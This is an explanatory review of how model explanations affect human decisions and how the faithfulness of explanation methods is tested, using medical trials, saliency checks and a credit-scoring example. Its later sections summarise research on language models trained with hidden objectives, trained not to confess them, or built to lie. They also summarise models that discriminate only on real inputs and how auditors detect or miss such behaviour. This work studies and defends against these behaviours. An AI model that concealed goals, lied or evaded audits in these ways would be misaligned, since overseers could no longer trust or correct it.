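The largest gain came from a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. A control group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.

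Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, 30.4% of radiologists who saw the reasoning followed the diagnosis, compared with 30.6% of those who saw the plain version. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from elsewhere. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not, and radiologists who saw the reasoning were also more willing to accept a right diagnosis that came with a faulty explanation. When the researchers kept only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage, though this left out cases where the model's help could have made the most difference.

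The evidence of harm is clearer for the lists. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice in 63.3% of cases when the explanation was correct and in 80.0% when it was not. The corresponding figures for a plain diagnosis were 25.0% and 30.6%. Doctors routinely make such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early, so this format might have seemed the safest of the three.

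### Why explanations can increase overreliance

One cause is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without judging what the explanation says. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes studies in which explanations raised trust and overreliance in this way. HospiMedica reports that the vaguer explanations in the skin disease experiments were often more convincing. A vague explanation contains fewer statements that a reader could find false. Language models make the problem worse because, as *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) points out, they can write persuasively regardless of their confidence in the answer.

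Explanations that point to a place in an image can have the same effect. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports that doctors may rely too much on AI when it marks a specific area of an X-ray. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation. Written explanations led to overreliance, but the most useful kind combined them with heatmaps. Explanations did harm when their correctness did not match that of the AI's advice, such as when the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors. The opposite mismatch, a sound-looking explanation of a wrong answer, is more dangerous because it removes a reason to doubt the answer.

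Explanations can also make decisions worse when people are short of time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Three of those 11 still reported some overreliance or a similar bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. For example, a loan officer with two minutes for each application may read only the explanation.

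Too much detail can lead to overreliance or reduce trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review in which confusing or mentally demanding explanations either had no effect on clinicians' trust or reduced it. But length alone did not cause the radiologists' overreliance, since the lists of diagnoses averaged 209 words and the step-by-step reasoning averaged 189. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering diseases that are not on it.

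The timing of an explanation may matter too. In the skin disease experiments, people relied more on the AI if they saw the explanation before forming their own opinion. *To Trust or to Think* proposes cognitive forcing functions, design features that make people think before accepting an answer, and reports that they can reduce overreliance. For example, an interface might require a doctor to enter a diagnosis before showing the model's.

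Committing to an answer first can also make people reject good advice. When students' first answers to the puzzles differed from the AI's, the least confident students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, and the most confident 35.9%. Cohen and colleagues note that such resistance helps only when the AI is wrong. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came early, but hardly at all once the doctors had formed a hypothesis. Asking for a first answer is therefore most useful when the model's errors are frequent or serious.

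### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. Its main example is the task of deciding whether a maze has a path to the exit. Someone who sees only the AI's "yes" must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. This works even if the explanation isn't faithful, meaning that the drawn path has nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer. The check is less useful when the path does cross a wall, because the explanation is then wrong but another path may still exist.

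One review used 29 results from earlier experiments to compare people with AI help to people alone and the AI alone. People with AI help did better than both in all five cases where the explanation let them verify the AI's answer. They did so in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three they did just as well when given only the AI's answer and its confidence. Most of the explanations in those 24 cases listed important features or highlighted words. These may show what influenced the model, but a reader usually can't tell from them whether the answer is right.

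The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. They also counted written reasons for logical reasoning questions among the explanations that don't let people verify an answer, yet such reasons helped the students with the LSAT questions. Fok and Weld acknowledge that verification is a matter of degree. A student who reads that an argument confuses a cause with a coincidence can check this against the passage, although doing so takes more effort than following a line through a maze.

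That effort is central to the account that Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) give in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In their view, people weigh the cost of checking an answer against the benefit. SmarterArticles reports that they ran five maze studies with 731 participants, in which the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected overreliance. A simple version of the account is that a person checks an answer if

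$$q\,B > c$$

where $q$ is her estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, $B$ is the benefit of catching an error and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose a loan officer thinks that one recommendation in five is wrong, an error costs the bank £1,000, and a proper check costs £150 of her time. The expected benefit is £200, so she checks. If a fluent explanation persuades her that only one in ten is wrong, the benefit falls to £100 and she stops checking. If the explanation also reduces the cost of a check to £20, she will continue even though she trusts the model more.

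The account may also explain why heatmaps sometimes reduce overreliance. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment with mammograms, some of them manipulated. Among the least experienced radiologists, automation bias, the tendency to follow the AI uncritically, fell from 41.7% to 20.0% with heatmaps. A radiologist can judge whether the highlighted area contains a tumour. About one manipulated case in five still led to a biased decision, possibly because readers misinterpreted the heatmaps or gave too much weight to the AI's confidence.

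In many decisions, people can verify little about a model's recommendation before they act on it. An explanation can't show a loan officer whether an applicant will repay over the next five years, but it can help her check the facts behind the recommendation. For example, the bank's model had read months of employment as years. An officer could have seen this in seconds by comparing the SHAP explanation with the application, but reading only the explanation would have given her another reason to approve the loan.

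## Which tests show that an explanation method is faithful?

Whether explanations help people is weak evidence of whether they are faithful, so researchers also test explanation methods directly. Because nobody knows the correct explanation of a black-box model in advance, most tests check for something a faithful method should do, such as change its explanation when the model changes. An unfaithful method may also pass, so a good way to judge a test is to look for a useless explanation that would pass it.

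### Scrambling the model

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. If a map looks the same for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot describe the connection between the images and their correct labels.

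Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. After several blocks of layers were randomized, the Integrated Gradients map of a bird still showed the bird's outline, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

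A pass shows only that the explanation depends on the weights. A program that used the weights as a random seed for shuffling the pixels would pass, although its maps would be worthless. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that noise does very well on this test. The structural similarity index, which testers often use to compare two maps $A$ and $B$, contains the factor

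$$\frac{c+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{c+\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

where the covariance and variances are those of the pixel values in matching patches of the two maps, and $c$ is a small constant. If the maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero, the index is close to zero, and the tester concludes that scrambling the model changed the explanation completely. The test therefore favours grainy maps, such as those from plain gradients.

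Failing this test does not prove that a method is unfaithful either. Binder and colleagues scrambled only the upper layers of an image classifier. If the lower layers do not respond to part of an image, such as the surface of a lake, that part cannot affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after the scrambling. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer. When the researchers scrambled one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful explanation should therefore have changed only partly.

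The choice of images also affects the result. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even an untrained network may produce a map that highlights it. They designed tasks in which a trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object that belonged to a particular list. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for an untrained one, so it passed the test, as did plain gradients. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to show which method is better.

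### Removing the features that matter

Deletion tests remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. Insertion tests start from an empty or blurred input and add features back in order of importance. For tabular data, a common measure is the prediction gap on important features (PGI), the average change in the output when a tester adds noise to the top-ranked features. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same measure for the lowest-ranked features. A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

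The meaning of a pass depends on the values the tester substitutes for the removed ones. Suppose an explanation for the toy bank's applicant ranks employment above income. If the tester substitutes averages, removing employment changes her score by 15 points and removing income changes it by 10, so the explanation passes. With zeros, the same explanation fails, because removing employment changes her score by 5 points and removing income changes it by 30.

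*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) shows that the design of such a test can decide in advance which method will win. Many tests treat the attributions $e$ as the slopes of a linear model and measure its error on artificial inputs $z$ around the real input $x$:

$$\sum_{z}\big(f(z)-f(x)-e\cdot(z-x)\big)^2$$

The best explanation by this measure is the one that makes the sum smallest. If the artificial inputs come from adding random noise, that explanation is essentially the one LIME gives, and as the noise shrinks, it becomes the gradient. If the inputs mix the person's values with averages, using suitable weights, the best explanation is the one SHAP gives. A good score may therefore mean only that the method and the test share the same assumptions.

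Removing features also creates inputs unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the necessary information, so the original network must have failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

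ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch. The sooner accuracy falls, the better the ranking. A test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features and the worst possible ranking, which put the only four informative features last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, making the ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

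Under ROAR, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking on three collections of photographs. Two variants that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance, did much better. The comparison required training 1,350 networks, five for each combination of 18 rankings, five levels of removal and three collections.

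Retraining also replaces the model that the explanations describe. If $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ and the original model uses only $x_1$, a faithful explanation ranks $x_1$ first. Removing $x_1$ doesn't reduce the new model's accuracy, because it can learn to use $x_2$ instead, so the faithful explanation scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and recommend testing several levels of removal.

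The removed area can reveal the answer. Suppose a heatmap outlines the tumour on every X-ray that shows one. Blanking out the highlighted area leaves a tumour-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how a variant called ROAD is meant to prevent this by filling the gap with noisy estimates of the missing pixels.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a way to raise ROAR scores without improving the explanation. Let $M$ be the model, $A$ a saliency map and $g$ an operation, such as blurring, that uses neither the model nor the data. A basic result of information theory says that

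$$I(M;\,g(A)) \le I(M;\,A)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing the map in this way cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the score. Song and colleagues traced the effect to a bias towards blurry maps, and saw the same pattern with ROAD. A developer could therefore move up a ROAR ranking by blurring her maps.

### Stable explanations can be constant

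Stability tests compare the explanations of similar inputs. A common score is the largest value of

$$\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

over inputs $x'$ close to $x$, where a lower value means a more stable explanation. A bank that sent every applicant the same list of reasons would score 0, the best possible result, whatever its model did. For the toy rule, the gradient also scores 0 because it is the same for every applicant, and there it is correct. The score cannot distinguish these two cases.

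Some engineers explain the same input several times with different random seeds. This can reveal sampling noise, but a developer can make the results identical by fixing the seed, without making them more accurate.

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) found in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* that a stable explanation method can be systematically wrong. They compared six ways of explaining decision trees on 24 synthetic datasets with two features each. A local surrogate method gave the most stable explanations on average, but it also gave too much importance to a feature that was irrelevant to the outcome. They consider neither this method nor LIME suitable for data with irrelevant features.

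### Truth about the data and truth about the model

Researchers can use synthetic data to compare an explanation with a known answer. Alonso and Carbó (2022) did this at the Banco de España, Spain's central bank, in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*. They generated 250 datasets that resembled loan records, each with 45 to 100 features and a default rate of 3% to 7%. For each feature, they chose how much its values overlapped between defaulters and other borrowers, and how many values were noisy, missing or out of place. They ranked the features by the sum of these four quantities, with the lowest sum as the most important.

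They then trained two models to predict default and compared the true ranking with rankings from SHAP and permutation importance. Their measure of agreement was

$$(1-\rho)\sum_{d\ge 1}\rho^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$

where $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ features in each ranking. With $\rho=0.925$, the top ten positions carry more than three quarters of the weight. Identical rankings score 1, and two random rankings of 71 features, the median number, would score about 0.18. The averages were:

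| Model | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.663 | 0.564 |
| Neural network | 0.558 | 0.555 |

Both methods found much of the right ranking, and SHAP was clearly better for the boosted trees. But SHAP's score for those trees ranged from 0.337 to 0.867 across datasets, so the average is a poor estimate of its score on any one of them. In one dataset, SHAP ranked the features that were truly second and third 10th and 15th. The features were also almost uncorrelated, which removes one of the main causes of misleading explanations. Alonso and Carbó acknowledge this and expect different results for correlated data.

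As in the Bank Underground simulation, the true ranking describes the data, not the model. The neural network predicted defaults less accurately than the boosted trees, so it had probably learned less about which features matter. If so, a faithful explanation of the network would disagree with the true ranking. The ranking is also partly a convention, because it rests on the assumption that a given share of missing values does exactly as much harm as the same amount of overlap.

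One of Ayad and colleagues' datasets shows the difference between the two kinds of truth. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ was perfectly correlated with $x_1$. A decision tree and a random forest both predicted the outcome perfectly, but the tree used only $x_1$, while the forest's own importance scores were 0.49 for $x_1$ and 0.51 for $x_2$. An explanation that gave the two features equal credit would match the researchers' definition of the truth and describe the forest well, but it would be wrong about the tree.

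To test faithfulness, an evaluator needs a model whose workings she knows. She can write the model's rule herself or, like Yona and Greenfeld, design a task that a model can solve in only one way. If she plants a rule through training, she also has to check that the model learned it, as was done in the study that planted hospital tags in X-rays.

Even when the model's rule is known, the evaluator must decide what counts as a correct attribution. Some benchmarks use a linear model's coefficients. For the toy bank, these are 1 for income and 5 for employment, so the benchmark would rank employment first for every applicant. SHAP gives −20 for income and 0 for employment to an applicant who earns £20,000 and has been in her job for four years. This correctly compares her with the average applicant, but the benchmark would count it as an error. Scores based only on the order and signs of the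 coefficients also ignore large differences between models. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* notes that such a score is the same for a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 as for one with weights of 0.99 and 0.98.

### AXE: predicting the model's output from the top features

Models that predict equally well can use different features, and explanations might help a developer choose between them. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that a test of explanations should detect these differences but ignore how a model behaves on off-distribution inputs. Their metric, AXE, is based on the principle that the features an explanation identifies as important should predict the model's output well.

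To calculate AXE, a program takes the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest for each case. It finds the $k$ other cases in the data that are most similar on those features alone, and uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to guess the model's output for the original case. The score is the share of cases for which the guess is right. The program never runs the model on an artificial input.

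The team's 2025 paper illustrates this with four clusters of points centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 if $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For the point (2, 2), an explanation that names $x_1$ leads to neighbours with positive $x_1$, which all have an output of 1, so the guess is right. An explanation that names $x_2$ leads to neighbours from both upper clusters, and about half of their outputs are 0. PGI has difficulty with this simple model. Noise in $x_2$ never changes the output, and noise in $x_1$ changes it only if it moves the point by more than 2. Both explanations therefore score 0 when there is little noise, and adding a lot of noise puts many of the altered points outside the clusters.

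Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on deceptive models from Slack and others, which decided by race or gender on real cases but by harmless features on artificial inputs. The researchers wrote explanations that each named one feature, then checked whether the true explanation scored higher than those naming a harmless decoy. It did under AXE for all ten models, scoring 0.955 to 1.000 against 0.680 to 0.765 for the decoys. PGI failed this test for three models and PGU for seven.

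The older metrics did even worse than these counts suggest, because the true explanation was compared only with the decoys. For one model of criminal risk, PGI was 0.006 for the true explanation and 0 for the decoy, but 0.067 for explanations that named other features. PGI gave the true explanation the highest score for only four of the ten models, and PGU did so for two.

The result is good evidence that AXE resists this particular attack, but AXE measures whether a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. If $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ and the model uses only $x_1$, an explanation that names $x_2$ gets a perfect score. Because AXE depends only on the data and the model's outputs for them, any explanation also scores the same for two models with identical outputs on those data, even if one uses $x_1$ and the other $x_2$. AXE can therefore help distinguish equally accurate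 models only if their predictions differ for some of the data.

The AXE score should also be compared with a baseline. If a model approves 90% of applicants, neighbours chosen by an irrelevant feature will usually have been approved, so a useless explanation will score about 0.9. The score can also miss features that matter only in combination. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two independent features is positive, neither feature alone predicts the output, so with $n=1$ every explanation scores about 0.5. AXE ignores the signs of the attributions, and Rawal and colleagues developed it only for local feature attributions on tabular data.

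### Planted objectives in language models

Researchers can also create a test with a known answer by training a language model to pursue an objective that they keep secret from the auditors. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a test, organised as a game. According to the summary by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, a team with the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, while a team that could only send prompts and read the answers did not.

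This is a more realistic test than a synthetic table, because the auditors had to form their own hypotheses about a large model. But it measures the success of a whole investigation. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show whether tools for reading the model's internals were necessary. To measure one tool's contribution, researchers would need to compare similar teams with and without it. Evidence from the model's internals and its training data can also be complementary. For example, explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations led Anthropic's researchers to the faulty training data behind its Russian replies.

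Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to audit other models in three tasks with known answers. They varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor was. In one task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported a classifier's answer to a different input. Access to the classifier's hidden layers was decisive for detecting this, and the early layers helped most. For estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than greater access did.

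The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The examples came from *Liars' Bench*, a collection of lies and honest replies by language models. *Liars' Bench* had found that existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that a reader could not recognise from the conversation alone. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial, and access to more layers added little. On kinds of lie missing from the auditor's training data, more access did not always help, but a larger auditor did.

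A detector that finds one planted behaviour may therefore miss another. It may also miss behaviour that arises by accident, because deliberate training could leave clearer traces. These experiments mainly tested detection, and a detector can correctly flag a lie without explaining what caused it.

### How far do the tests agree?

Different tests often favour different methods. The results for three ways of making saliency maps conflict even though all of them concern image classifiers:

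| Test | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled weights, standard images (Adebayo and colleagues) | Pass | Outline stays, signs change | Fail |
| Scrambled weights, special tasks (Yona and Greenfeld) | Pass | Not tested | Pass |
| Replacing regions with a blurred copy (Binder and colleagues) | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Removal and retraining (Hooker and colleagues) | No better than random | No better than random | No better than random |

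Some published tests support using Guided Backpropagation, and others support rejecting it. The studies used different networks and images, which may account for some of the conflict. But when Binder and colleagues ran both a scrambling test and a blurring test, the methods still ranked differently on the two.

Metrics for tabular data have similar problems. Rawal and colleagues (2025) compared seven explanation methods on four datasets and found that six measures of agreement with a linear model's coefficients disagreed substantially with each other. One of the seven methods assigned importance at random, yet PGI and PGU both ranked it surprisingly high. If a metric cannot distinguish a random method from the rest, its rankings deserve little trust.

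Even if every test agreed, a high score would not show that a method suits a particular task. The Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays changed when researchers scrambled the network's final layers, but they separated correct findings from wrong ones no better than guessing at the training hospital. The toy bank's SHAP values would do well on most of the tests in this section. They change if the rule changes, similar applicants receive similar values, and the top-ranked feature has the largest effect when a tester replaces each feature with its average. But the applicant could not have learned from them that a new job would reset her years of employment.

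## How can evaluators find the failure conditions before release?

Suppose the toy bank replaces its simple rule with a large collection of decision trees that uses 24 features, and plans to explain the new model with interventional SHAP. The bank's letters to refused applicants will list the four features with the most negative SHAP values. Its engineers want to use the same values to look for shortcuts in the model. An evaluator has to find out whether SHAP is good enough for each job.

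She can do this in seven steps: state the claim, list the method's assumptions, measure whether they hold, plant flaws, query the model directly, test the explanations on users, and record where the bank may use the method. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, but the full sequence is a reasoned proposal. The bank's figures are invented.

### State the claim and list the assumptions

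The evaluator needs claims she can test, and "the explanations should be accurate" is too vague. For the letters, she writes that the four listed features lowered the applicant's score more than any others, compared with applicants who only just passed. For the engineers, she writes that someone who looks at 200 explanations will notice if the model relies on a shortcut. She also notes that the letters do not claim that changing a listed feature would get the applicant a loan. She fixes the comparison group, software settings and random seeds before seeing the results, so that nobody can choose them later to get the most convenient explanation.

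Next she lists what must be true for SHAP to support each claim. The comparison group must suit the reader's question. The model must give sensible scores to the artificial applicants that SHAP creates. The reader must understand that each value is a comparison and not a forecast. The conditions differ for other methods, and the table covers the main ones.

| Failure condition | Warning sign | Test | Response |
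|---|---|---|---|
| The output changes irregularly near the input | Raising and lowering a feature have effects of very different sizes | Vary the feature over a realistic range | Report the whole range, not one number |
| Features depend on each other | A classifier recognises the method's artificial inputs | Retrain the model and compare outputs on those inputs | Group the features or use a conditional method |
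| Reasonable settings give different answers | The top reasons change with the baseline or method | Rerun with several baselines and retrained models | Fix the settings in advance and name the comparison group |
| The model relies on an unsuspected shortcut | Accuracy falls sharply on data from another source | Plant flaws without telling the testers | Use explanations to suggest tests, not to clear the model |
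| Explanations are worse for a small group | Few cases and wide margins of error | Repeat every check for each group | Collect more cases, or withhold approval for that group |
| The model, data or population changes after release | A new version, form or mix of applicants | Recalculate the explanations and repeat the checks | Suspend the explanations until they pass |
| A language model's reasoning omits an influence | The answer changes with a detail that the reasoning never mentions | Change only that detail in many cases | Do not present the reasoning as the full reason |
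| A label or patch misdescribes the model's internals | The label comes from one dataset, or a part has more effect than the whole | Check the label on the task's own data and patch the whole state | Treat the finding as a hypothesis |
| Readers accept wrong answers | Confidence rises but caught errors do not | Run a randomised trial that includes wrong recommendations | Change or remove the explanation |

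### Measure the data and the model

The evaluator uses recent applications for these measurements, because applicants may have changed since the training data was collected. She computes the correlation between each pair of features, and she also trains a small model to predict each feature from the rest, since pairwise correlations can miss a feature that depends on several others at once. In the bank's data, no pair has a correlation above 0.6, yet debt and income together almost perfectly predict the ratio of debt to income.

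She then measures how unrealistic SHAP's artificial applicants are. She mixes 5,000 of them with 5,000 real applications and trains a classifier on half of the mixture to tell them apart. On the other half, it labels 62% of the artificial applicants and 5% of the real ones as artificial. The difference, 57 percentage points, is a lower bound on how far the two populations diverge. If she paired as many artificial applicants as possible with identical real ones, at least 57% would have no match. A better classifier might show that the true share is higher.

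This is only a warning, because a model can behave sensibly on impossible applicants, as the toy rule did. To check whether this model does, she retrains it ten times with different random seeds. The versions typically differ by one point on real applicants and by eight on artificial ones, so the SHAP values depend heavily on scores that the training data did not determine. When she makes the software treat debt, income and their ratio as one group, the eight-point difference falls to two, which she accepts. The letters become less specific, since the group now counts as one reason. The classifier is a tested idea, since ManifoldShap uses one to discard unrealistic inputs, but the comparison of retrained models is a reasoned proposal.

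To see how irregular the model is near an applicant, she moves one feature by a realistic amount $h$ in each direction and calculates

$$c = f(x+h) - 2f(x) + f(x-h)$$

The quantity $c$ is the score after a step up in income, minus twice the current score, plus the score after an equal step down. It is zero for a linear model. Suppose an applicant on £30,000 scores 44, and would score 41 on £25,000 and 52 on £35,000. Then $c = 52 - 88 + 41 = 5$. A £5,000 raise would add eight points and a £5,000 cut would remove only three, so no single number describes the effect of income on her score. The step has to be realistic because the output of decision trees is flat almost everywhere and jumps between the flat stretches, so the slope at any one point is nearly always zero.

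She repeats the measurements for each group of applicants. If a check contradicts the letters of 2 out of 40 recent graduates, the 95% confidence interval for the graduates' error rate runs from 0.6% to 17%, so she cannot conclude that graduates receive explanations as good as everyone else's. Popoola and Sheppard propose a six-step workflow for such comparisons, from automated metrics to checks with people. In their illustration, two applicants differ only in their protected group and both receive loans, but debt counts more heavily against one of them in the explanation. An evaluator who compared only the decisions would miss this. They also state that no post-hoc method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

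### Plant flaws, including secret ones

To test whether the engineers would notice a shortcut, a colleague who takes no part in the testing makes several altered versions of the training data and retrains the model on each by the bank's normal procedure. In one version, most past defaulters have the same branch code. Another includes the number of reminder letters each customer received, which the bank can know only after a missed payment. A third makes the model penalise applicants who are under 25 and also rent. The engineers know that branch codes might be a flaw, but nobody tells them about the other flaws or how many of the models are clean. A detection counts only if they name the flaw, because a vague suspicion would not help anyone fix it.

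The colleague has to confirm that each model learned its flaw. She can apply the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used for X-rays to tabular data by taking 1,000 applications that the model approves, changing only the branch code, and counting how many the model then refuses. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a similar study of text classifiers, in which the success of an attribution method depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset, so the bank cannot rely on results from someone else's model.

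Experiments with language models show that a flaw planted by researchers may not reliably appear in a model's behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to avoid confessing it. They also released smaller versions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models against criteria registered in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. Only seven passed. If a tool fails to find the flaw in one of the other six, the flaw may be barely present.

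*How to train your model organism* (2026) also requires the altered model to remain about as capable as the original and to show no obvious signs of the alteration in its text or activations on ordinary prompts.

In AuditBench, an automated investigator examined models that each had a planted behaviour, and made ten guesses at what the behaviour was. With ordinary conversation alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, which used a second model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and one that steered the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%. These rates do not measure false alarms, because the test included no models without a planted behaviour.

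How researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training not to confess.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that benchmarks of models trained narrowly on one behaviour seem to overstate how well tools that read internals work. *Would this change your answer?* cites work by Minder and colleagues to suggest that this is because narrow training often leaves a trace in the activations, such as a topic that appears nowhere in the prompt. In that paper's own experiments, the natural behaviours depended on something in the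 prompt, and the tools usually failed to connect that cause with the behaviour.

The bank can reduce this problem by planting the flaws in the original training data, where accidental ones would arise, instead of adjusting a finished model. But little evidence shows how well results for planted credit flaws predict results for accidental ones.

### What the detection rates mean

Suppose that 10% of models like the bank's rely on a shortcut. In the planted-flaw tests, the engineers detect 90% of the flawed models but raise false alarms on 40% of the clean ones. Among 1,000 models, they would get these results:

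| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No shortcut | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 450 flagged models, or 20%, have a shortcut. Of the 550 that pass, ten do, or 1.8%. Bayes' rule gives the first result in a form that is easy to reuse with other numbers. It multiplies the odds before the test by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

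$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.9}{0.4}=\frac{1}{4}$$

Odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 20%, so a flag should lead to a direct test of the suspected feature, not to rejection of the model. Even perfect detection would raise that probability only to 22%, while reducing the false alarm rate to 10% would raise it to 50%.

The detection rate is itself an estimate. Suppose the engineers find all 20 of 20 planted flaws. A method that misses a share $m$ of flaws would still achieve this with probability $(1-m)^{20}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $m$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

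$$m = 1-0.05^{1/20} \approx 13.9\%$$

To lower the bound to 5%, the engineers would have to find all the flaws in a test of 59, and to lower it to 1%, all the flaws in a test of 299. The same calculation applies to false alarms, so even with none on 20 unflawed models, the false-alarm rate could still be 13.9%. If the rates of missed flaws and false alarms were both that high, only 41% of flagged models would have a shortcut, even though the engineers had judged all 40 test models correctly.

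The 1.8% and the 13.9% apply only to the kinds of flaw that the colleague planted. The calculations treat the planted flaws as a random sample of the flaws that could occur, but she could choose only from those she thought of. Planting 20 different branch codes is closer to one trial than to 20, and planting more would not show whether the engineers miss other kinds of flaw. If half of all real flaws are of other kinds and the engineers miss all of those, the overall miss rate could be as high as 57% even after a perfect score.

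The lie-detection experiments by Goyal and colleagues show how large the drop can be. With the most data and full access, their detectors ranked a random lie above a random honest reply 99% of the time when the lie was of the kind they had trained on. For other kinds the average was 67%, and for one kind the detectors for two of the language models did no better than guessing. The bank can get some idea of its own drop by holding back an entire kind of flaw from practice. For example, the engineers could practise on branch codes and reminder letters, and the colleague could then score them only on penalties for combinations of features. Keeping the flaws secret stops the testers from looking only for what they expect, but the test still covers only flaws that someone thought of.

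### Query the model, then test the explanations on people

Direct queries have the strongest support of any step, from both proofs and experiments. For each of 500 refused applicants, the evaluator replaces the top-listed feature with values from applicants who only just passed, and checks whether the score rises. If the software treats several features as a group, she replaces the whole group. A score that does not rise suggests, but does not prove, that the letter is wrong. SHAP also averages over changes made together with other features, so it can disagree with the query when features matter only in combination. She examines those cases individually. She also asks questions that SHAP cannot answer, for example by changing only the branch code to see whether any decision changes.

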